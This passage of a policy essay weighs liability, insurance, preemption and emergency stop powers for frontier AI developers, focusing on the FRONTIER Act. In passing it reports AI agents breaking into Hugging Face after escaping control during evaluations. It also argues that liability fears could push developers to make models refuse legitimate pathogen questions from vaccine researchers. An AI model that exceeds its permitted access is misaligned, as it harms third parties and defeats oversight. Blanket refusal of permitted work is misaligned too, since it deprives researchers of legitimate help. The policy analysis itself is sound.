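Malpractice law is probably the hardest case to reconcile with the theory that liability improves safety. American doctors face frequent lawsuits, yet *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello and colleagues, 2020), a review of 37 studies published since 1990, found little evidence that patients are safer as a result. Of the 20 studies that examined deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with the risk of being sued and 5 found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of hospital readmissions and avoidable admissions found a link.

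Most of this research compares states that limited damages with states that didn't. A limit makes fairly little difference to a doctor whose insurer pays the damages, and malpractice premiums usually depend more on specialty and location than on a doctor's own record. Many injured patients also never sue. In a study of New York hospitals in 1984, fewer than 2 per cent of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. The research may therefore show only that weak liability has little effect.

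Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied American military hospitals, where service members can't sue over malpractice but their families can. (Since 2020 service members have been able to file claims with the Defense Department, but the study used earlier data.) The study found suggestive evidence that this immunity cut hospital spending by about 5 per cent without measurably harming patients. That result supports the fear that liability produces wasteful precautions, although military doctors also answer to their superiors.

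More recent work is less discouraging. Zabinski and Black (2022) studied five states that capped damages in the early 2000s and found that preventable injuries in hospitals gradually became more common than in other states. The effect took years to appear, so a short study could have missed it.

Liability can also make the people it protects less careful. In 1994 Congress ended most lawsuits against the makers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012) found that accidents became less likely when a plane passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. This result applies only where potential victims control much of the risk, so it could apply to a water company that can change its default passwords but not to somebody exposed to an engineered virus.

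### Does liability stop companies inventing things?

The evidence is mixed, even in work by the same two economists. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) found that after American states limited doctors' liability, inventors filed fewer patents for medical devices, especially in fields where patients sued most often. Doctors who feared lawsuits had apparently been willing to pay for safer equipment. Patents are a weak measure of safety, though, because they count inventions, and most patented devices never reach a patient.

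*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found the opposite effect for medical implants. Around 1990, a small manufacturer of jaw implants went bankrupt after its product failed, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Patents for implants fell by roughly a third relative to patents for other medical devices. Patents for the materials didn't fall significantly, presumably because implants were a tiny part of the materials market. The shock was unusually severe, so it is a poor guide to the effect of ordinary liability.

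Viscusi and Moore (1993) found a pattern that fits both results. In American manufacturing, research spending rose with liability costs up to a point, but fell as those costs became very high.

The implant case is the more worrying one for AI. DuPont earned almost nothing from implants, so it was easy to abandon them even though patients needed them. A developer might treat some uses of a general-purpose model the same way. If answering questions about pathogens brings in $1 million a year and exposes the developer to billions of dollars in claims, the developer will probably make the model refuse all such questions, including those from vaccine researchers. In 1998 Congress responded to the implant shortage by protecting companies that supplied only raw materials from liability. That was sensible for a supplier of Teflon, but a frontier developer has far more control over what its model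 does.

### Medicines: safety and delay under prior approval

Drug regulation is the best-known system of approval before release, and its most famous success was keeping thalidomide off the US market. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), received an application to sell the drug in 1960. The law then let a new drug go on sale after 60 days unless officials objected. Kelsey kept asking for more evidence until doctors in Europe discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed around 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States.

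In 1962 Congress replaced automatic approval with a requirement that the FDA approve each drug, and made companies prove that their drugs worked. Peltzman (1973) estimated that the number of new drugs then fell by more than half, with little sign that the remaining ones were better. But he compared the years before and after the law, so some of the fall may have had other causes. Thalidomide had frightened drug companies everywhere, and other countries also saw fewer new drugs.

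Later research measured the harm from delay more directly. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, which made reviews much faster. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that later proved unsafe at no more than 56,000 years, so the estimated gain was at least 2.5 times the loss. The estimate depends on converting economic benefits into years of life, and it counts harm only from drugs that companies withdrew from the market.

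Adding staff and imposing deadlines can have different effects, though. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that the FDA approved unusually many drugs just before its deadlines, and that those drugs later had more safety problems. FDA officials disputed some of the data, but a larger study in 2012 found a similar pattern. A legislature that licenses AI models should therefore be more willing to pay for reviewers than to impose a strict deadline.

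Medical devices offer a rare comparison between approval and liability. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers studied types of device that the FDA had moved to less demanding review. After the change, companies introduced more and better devices, and deaths and serious injuries didn't measurably increase. For some types they fell, possibly because manufacturers lost the protection from lawsuits that strict approval had given them. The FDA presumably relaxed its rules for devices it already considered fairly safe, so the study doesn't show that it could safely have done the same for all devices.

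### How far the evidence stretches

After 1995 Michigan still had hundreds of leaks a year, so researchers could measure a change in the leak rate within a few years. AI catastrophes would be too rare for that. Suppose frontier developers made 40 releases a year like the one in the running example. Without the $300 million precaution, a disaster would happen about once in 25 years, and with it, about once in 50 years. Researchers would need centuries of data to tell those rates apart, and each disaster during that time would cost $1 trillion.

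The other industries also had precautions that people understood. Steel tanks corrode, and manufacturers sold tanks that didn't, so an insurer could set a sensible premium based on a tank's age and material. Trout expects AI insurers to rely on models of how a disaster might happen, because there will be too few claims to learn from. Those models might be good, but the Michigan results aren't evidence either way.

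Trout argues in his later article that insurance has less potential to reduce small risks and accidents to customers, because market pressure already encourages care there. If he is right, insurance might reduce catastrophic risk more than studies of fuel tanks suggest. This argument is theoretical, and Michigan's insurers were pricing leaks that cost about as much as a house, far less than a catastrophe would.

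| Finding | Harm in the study | Which AI harms does it bear on? |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums based on risk reduce accidents (Yin and colleagues) | About $125,000 a leak | Small and medium incidents only |
| Compulsory bonds drive out companies that can't pay (Boomhower) | Mostly unplugged wells and rule violations | Small and medium incidents only, mainly at start-ups |
| Protecting parent companies increases pollution (Akey and Appel) | Continuing emissions | Probably all sizes, since larger claims give more reason to use a subsidiary |
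| Malpractice liability has little clear effect on safety (Mello and colleagues) | Injury to one patient at a time | Small incidents only |
| Very heavy liability can end the supply of a useful product (Galasso and Luo) | Many lawsuits over one failed implant | Medium incidents, and perhaps catastrophes |
| Prior approval can stop a disaster but delays useful products (drug studies) | From one patient to thousands | Medium incidents, and some catastrophes |

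Thalidomide comes closest to a catastrophe, since it would have exceeded California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries many times over. But drug regulators can ask for trials on thousands of patients before approving a medicine. No comparable trial could measure how likely a model is to help a terrorist, so an AI licensing agency would have to decide with much less evidence.

Near-miss damages rely on precautions against small failures also reducing large ones, and the Texas study gives this a little support. Blowouts are rarer and more dangerous than most rule violations, yet both became less common after the bond requirement. This evidence is more encouraging for the risk of loss of control than for the risk of biological weapons.

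Legislators could at least make AI rules easier to evaluate. If a law required hundreds of smaller AI companies to buy insurance, it could phase in the requirement by registration date, as Texas did, and researchers could then compare incidents at insured and uninsured companies. That comparison would reveal very little about frontier developers, because there are only a handful of them. For frontier developers, it would be better to start counting incidents, under one fixed definition, a year or two before the liability rule takes effect. Otherwise, a rise in reported incidents could mean either that models had become more dangerous or that companies were reporting incidents more honestly.

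## Fitting liability into state and federal law

California, New York and Illinois each decide what frontier developers must report, so only Congress could impose one definition of an incident on the whole country. A federal law that did this might displace state liability law as well as state reporting rules. Lawyers call this *preemption*. Victims sue mostly under state law, and Congress can replace their claims, set a minimum that states may exceed, or regulate developers and leave the claims alone.

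Suppose the water company with $40 million of ruined pumps wants to sue. If Congress had replaced state claims with a system of federal fines, the company would recover nothing. If Congress had set a federal minimum for liability, the company could rely on federal or state law, whichever was better for it. If Congress had left state claims alone, the company would bring the same negligence suit as now, and the result might depend on which state its pumps were in.

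Federal safety rules can coexist with damages under state law. States may not regulate nuclear safety, but in 1984 the Supreme Court held that this didn't bar a $10 million punitive award under Oklahoma law against a company that had let plutonium contaminate a worker, Karen Silkwood.

### How tort claims could disappear by accident

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit. The very largest would also need continuous assessment by an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department.

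The bill would preempt state law on outside audits, incident reports and what developers disclose about catastrophic risk. On these subjects, no state could enforce a "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that imposes new substantive obligations on developers. States would keep "generally applicable laws" that don't target AI developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI statutes as the intended targets.

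An ordinary negligence suit should survive, because negligence law applies to everyone. Both lawsuits over the Hugging Face break-in should also survive, because they rely on general laws about hacking, unfair business practices and public nuisance. A state statute making developers strictly liable for catastrophes would target AI developers, but would probably survive because liability isn't one of the three subjects.

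However, the clause doesn't mention tort claims or explain "requirement", a word that courts could read to include them. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on state "requirements" for certain medical devices blocked a patient's suit over a burst catheter, because a jury's verdict in effect imposes a requirement on the manufacturer. In 2002 it had allowed a suit over a boat propeller, partly because the boating statute displaced only "a law or regulation". The FRONTIER Act uses both kinds of wording. The claims most likely to be blocked are those closest to its three subjects, such as a claim that the developer should have warned the public what its model could do. A claim that the developer should have installed the $2 million safeguard is much less likely to be blocked.

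Even an explicit saving clause can fail to preserve state tort claims. A federal car safety law said that obeying it did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. In 2000 the Supreme Court still blocked a suit by a driver who argued that her 1987 Honda should have had an airbag. The Court's reason was that regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several restraint systems. An AI developer could make the same argument about any federal law that lets it choose its own precautions. A drafter who wants to keep tort claims should therefore write that the developer's freedom to choose protects it only from federal penalties, and that a jury may still find the choice careless.

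The word "new" could cause a different dispute, because California could argue that the duties in its 2025 act existed before the federal law and so are not new. Trahan's summary shows that the sponsors meant otherwise, but judges give more weight to a statute's text than to a summary. Deleting the word would prevent this dispute.

An earlier draft of the bill would have displaced more state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a 269-page discussion draft, released in June, that would have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. That phrase might well have covered a strict liability statute aimed at developers. The sponsors narrowed the clause after seven weeks of feedback, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing,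 then called the bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date", also on Capitol Releases. But the new clause has no expiry date, so a state that lost its reporting law would not get it back after three years.

The Senate draft that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed in September might have gone further. Stan noted at the time that nobody had published a text, so its terms are known only from unnamed aides and lobbyists. Rozen reported that it would stop states from enforcing their laws on certain AI risks, such as someone using a model to design a biological weapon. Defining preemption by risk is worse for victims than defining it by regulatory subject, because a suit by the families of people killed with that weapon would clearly concern the risk, and the developer would have a strong argument that Congress had preempted the suit.

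### One national rule or fifty

The usual argument for preemption is that developers can't sensibly train a different model for each state. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent a "patchwork of state regulations" and give developers "clear rules of the road". The argument is reasonable for safety rules that contradict one another, but weaker for reporting deadlines, because a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline.

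The argument is even weaker for damages. Carmakers and drug companies have long faced juries in all fifty states. Those juries may be generous to a local victim when an out-of-state company is paying, which is a fair reason to worry about very large punitive awards but doesn't justify removing compensation for ruined pumps.

A better argument for federal action is that a single state's liability law may be too weak to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose the $1 trillion disaster in the running example would harm people across the United States in proportion to population, and only California, with about 12 per cent of Americans, made developers pay. If courts applied the law of the place where each victim was harmed, the developer would owe $120 billion after a disaster. The $300 million precaution would reduce its expected liability by only $60 million, so the developer wouldn't buy it. States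 with 60 per cent of the population would have to adopt the same rule before the precaution was worth buying. California might do better by persuading courts to apply its law to all harm done by companies based there, which include several leading developers. This argument supports a federal liability rule, but it gives Congress no reason to abolish the state ones.

Opponents of preemption point out that states have acted while Congress has not. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the June draft a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum into a maximum. In the coalition letter that ARI published in September, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other signatories asked Congress for a strong floor that states could build on. Some conservatives also oppose preemption. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation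 bill* reports that Representative Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter", although many AI companies and Trump officials want it. When every state has the same rule, researchers also can't compare the effects of different rules. Economists could measure the effect of charging owners of fuel tanks for risk only because Michigan changed its law and Illinois didn't.

A federal floor also has a drawback, since developers would still have to follow every stricter state law. The two sides could compromise on a single national disclosure system of reports and audits, which would remove most of the duplicated paperwork, while still letting victims sue for damages under state law. The FRONTIER Act is fairly close to this, but it doesn't address tort.

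The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* raises the more practical objection that the bill would displace named state laws even though its own rules "might not survive review". A clause restoring the state laws if a court struck down the federal rules would solve this problem. The essay also criticizes the July bill for dropping the June draft's whistleblower protections, so an employee could lose their job after reporting a danger to the government. Losing those protections would hurt plaintiffs too, because employees are often the first people outside management to learn that a company skipped a test.

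### What compliance should earn

A *safe harbour* protects a developer from liability if it meets stated conditions. Its supporters argue that developers can't plan for the verdict of a future jury, which will know that a disaster happened and may find the missing precaution obvious. They say a company that has done everything the law required should know in advance whether it can be held liable. Insurers would also find such a company easier to cover.

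This argument's strength depends on the conditions. The Illinois proposal that OpenAI supported would have shielded merely careless developers in return for published reports. If the developer in the running example expects to pay $400 billion if the disaster happens, publishing the reports would save it up to $400 million on average. The reports may help outsiders, but they don't stop a criminal from building a worm.

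The act Illinois adopted has no such shield, and a state shield would have had limited reach anyway. If the worm ruined pumps in Indiana, the water company there would probably sue under Indiana law. A shield enacted by Congress would apply in every state, so developers have more to gain from it.

A federal safe harbour could be based on an outside evaluation instead of a developer's own reports. The FRONTIER Act doesn't make the evaluator's approval a defence, but a later amendment might, and the bill's standard would be a poor basis for that defence. Evaluators would have to ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the running example, the release is worth a total of $2 billion to the developer and everyone else, and it carries $1 billion of expected harm without the $300 million precaution, so the model passes without it. If passing gave the developer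 immunity, the developer would save $300 million by skipping the precaution, and society would lose $200 million.

Under negligence law, the test is instead whether one more precaution would be worth its cost. A model can be worth releasing and still lack a safeguard that any careful company would have added. A release with $2 billion of benefits would fail the bill's test only if its chance of causing the disaster were above 1 in 500, twice the risk in the example.

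The bill does give licensed evaluators immunity from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and an evaluator that had followed the rules could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct. This protection has a reasonable basis, because an evaluator with a few dozen staff could never pay for a $1 trillion disaster, and few people would take the job if it could ruin them.

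But the clause would give an evaluator more protection as the damage grew. If the worm ruined the pumps at one water company, the $40 million loss would be far below the bill's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe, so the company could probably sue a careless evaluator. If the same worm ruined pumps at 26 companies in one incident, the total would be $1.04 billion. None of them could sue the evaluator, even if it had lied in its report, because nobody had been hurt. The developer might also blame the evaluator at trial. Some states let a defendant assign part of the fault to somebody who can't be sued, and the victims then lose that part of their compensation.

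The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other medicines used in public health emergencies. That law also set up a fund for people injured by the medicines, but the bill's immunity clause includes no such fund. A lenient evaluator would mainly risk losing its licence if models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous. This could be an effective deterrent, because an evaluator's business depends on its licence, but it would not compensate victims.

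A legislature that wants to give developers a safe harbour could limit the harm from doing so in three ways. It could require specific precautions that officials know to be useful, end the protection after a year so that old standards don't become permanent, and withhold it from a developer that knew of a problem and ignored it. Under the third condition, OpenAI might have lost the protection even if it had passed its last evaluation, because it had alerts before the Hugging Face break-in.

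### Who may stop a release

Damages can't prevent the first disaster if a developer has decided to take the risk. The federal proposals therefore add a power to stop a model, and they differ over who would use it.

Under the FRONTIER Act it would be the commerce secretary. If the secretary thought that a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", the process would work like this:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, which can cover training and internal use as well as release. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
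2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue it, the secretary must issue a final order based on written findings. This lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs fresh findings.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Until then, no court can suspend the provisional order, except on a constitutional claim.

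A developer that broke an order could be fined up to $10 million a day. The release in the running example earns the developer $600 million over two years, or about $820,000 a day, so disobeying wouldn't be profitable. But an unnecessary order that stopped the release for 135 days, the length of a provisional order followed by one final order, would delay or destroy about $370 million of the $2 billion in benefits.

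The bill defines "imminent" badly. It means a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is any foreseeable and material risk of the listed disasters. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster is arguably present from the day a model is released. On that reading, the secretary could stop almost any frontier model, which the sponsors surely did not intend. A better definition would be based on how soon the harm might happen or how much more likely it had become.

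Anthropic's draft would require a judge to rule before a model is blocked. According to TechSpot, citing Politico, an evaluator that found a catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have to present its evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to block the model. This better protects developers from a commerce secretary who wants to block a model to help a favoured rival. But it is also slower, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face within days of the restarted evaluations.

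That incident might not have triggered either power. Its damage was far less than $1 billion, and the government would have had to predict that something far worse was about to happen. The government might at least have heard about the problem sooner, because the FRONTIER Act would make developers report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that after the break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models.

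The Senate negotiators would have let a company challenge a block in court. According to Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, their proposal would also have let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test models. Maria Cantwell wanted the national laboratories to test the most powerful models. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) described disagreements over how far the bill should go.

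| | FRONTIER Act | Senate negotiators' draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for its terms | Published bill | Unnamed aides and lobbyists | A draft that Politico obtained |
| Who can stop a model? | The commerce secretary | The government, with details unsettled | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| When does a court get involved? | After a final order | If the company challenges the decision | Before any block |
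| Effect on state law | Displaces rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Would block state laws on certain risks | Not reported |
| Can victims still sue the developer? | Probably | Unclear | Not reported |

The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft has a similar restriction. Such a rule would stop a president from improvising a ban under an unrelated law, but it would leave the government without an alternative if the new procedure is too slow.

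A government power to stop releases would also affect later lawsuits. If the government had examined a model and allowed its release, the developer would tell the jury that federal experts had found nothing wrong. But a finding that no catastrophe was imminent is very weak evidence that the developer took reasonable care. The statute should therefore provide that the absence of an order stopping release is not evidence of care.

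### The White House position

President Trump has favoured preemption without much new federal regulation. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that the administration considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or persuade Congress to pass a new statute overriding it. In its March 2026 framework, which opposed holding developers responsible for misuse by third parties, the White House asked Congress for such a statute.

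The administration has relied on voluntary measures for safety. An order in June 2026 set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. In September AI executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which TechSpot describes as relying largely on companies policing themselves. Trump called it "morally binding", which suggests that nobody can sue to enforce it directly. It might still matter in a negligence case, because a company that publicly promised a precaution and then skipped it would struggle to argue that the precaution was unreasonable. A safe harbour for companies that signed the accord would be bad for everyone else, because it would grant immunity in return for only a promise.

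On 14 September Trump said that the government already had adequate tools to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Rozen took this to suggest that he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules for AI. The Senate talks stalled later that month.

### After January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and take control in January. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) summarises a Reuters report that they plan bills on independent testing and consumer protection, and may also clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm. There is no specific bill yet.

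LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to two House committees on 23 July. Like any other pending bill, it will have to be reintroduced if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets. Democratic chairs will then decide which bills get hearings, so proposals such as Trahan's CLAIM Act and Cantwell's framework should have a much better chance of reaching a vote.

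The bills may not become law. Trump could veto them until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the veto threat creates an opening for light regulation that addresses the main concerns.

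Democrats can probably block a federal bill that overrides state laws and gives little in return, and Trump can veto one that adds liability and gives developers nothing. A deal might combine national reporting rules, which the companies want, with a clear statement that victims keep their claims. Without a deal, state statutes and ordinary tort law will still govern these cases, and state legislatures will have more reason to write their own liability rules.

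### Developers that leave, and developers in China

Thune told reporters in September that Congress could add guardrails "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race". Opponents of liability doubt this, arguing that if American developers have to pay for harm and foreign ones don't, companies will move abroad or fall behind China.

A developer that moved its laboratory to Singapore but kept its American customers would keep most of its liability, because American courts can usually hear a claim against a foreign company that sells a product in the United States and injures somebody there. To escape liability, the developer would have to give up those customers and keep its assets where an American judgment could not be enforced.

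Suppose a release earns $1 billion worldwide, 60 per cent of it from the United States. Under full strict liability, the developer buys the $300 million precaution, expects to pay $500 million in damages, and keeps $200 million. If it abandoned the American market and paid for neither precautions nor harm, it would keep $400 million, so it would gain by leaving. Under a negligence rule that worked perfectly, it would keep $700 million by staying. The objection is therefore much stronger against unlimited strict liability than against a duty of reasonable care. Even under strict liability, the developer would probably hesitate to leave, because it would also have to give up American investors, staff and data centres.

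Competition with China is a harder problem. If liability led an American developer to cancel a release and a Chinese company published an equally dangerous model without the precaution, Americans would face the same $1 billion of expected harm and have nobody to collect damages from. Liability for American companies makes sense only if it prevents more harm than it shifts to companies the law can't reach.

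There are some good replies to the objection that liability would help foreign rivals. Loss of control during an internal test in San Francisco would endanger Americans whatever Chinese companies do, and foreign rivals gain little if the developer investigates an alarm before restarting the test. A duty to protect model weights from theft helps the United States compete, because a rival that steals a model gets the results of the research without doing it. Liability also doesn't delay a careful release, whereas a compulsory review would. China regulates its own companies too. Since 2023 it has required many public AI services to pass a security assessment and register with the government, although the rules are largely about political content.

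None of this makes a Chinese developer pay for a disaster in America. Congress could make American companies liable for harm done by the foreign models they host, but anyone could still download the weights and run the model privately. Countries could also agree by treaty to enforce each other's judgments. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 already provides for this, but it would help very little here even if it bound both the United States and China. For injuries and property damage, it generally covers a judgment only if the harmful act took place in the country whose court issued it. If a Chinese company trained and released a model in China, an American judgment against it would usually fall outside the convention. The convention also lets courts refuse to enforce punitive damages, so it would be no use for Weil's near-miss awards.

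An AI treaty would have to give jurisdiction to the country where the harm occurred and say whether members must enforce awards that exceed the victim's loss. China would have little reason to accept these terms unless American developers could be sued in Chinese courts on the same basis, which American companies would surely resist. An agreement among the United States, Europe and other allies is more realistic. It would prevent a developer from escaping a judgment by moving between those countries, but the developer could still escape by moving to China.
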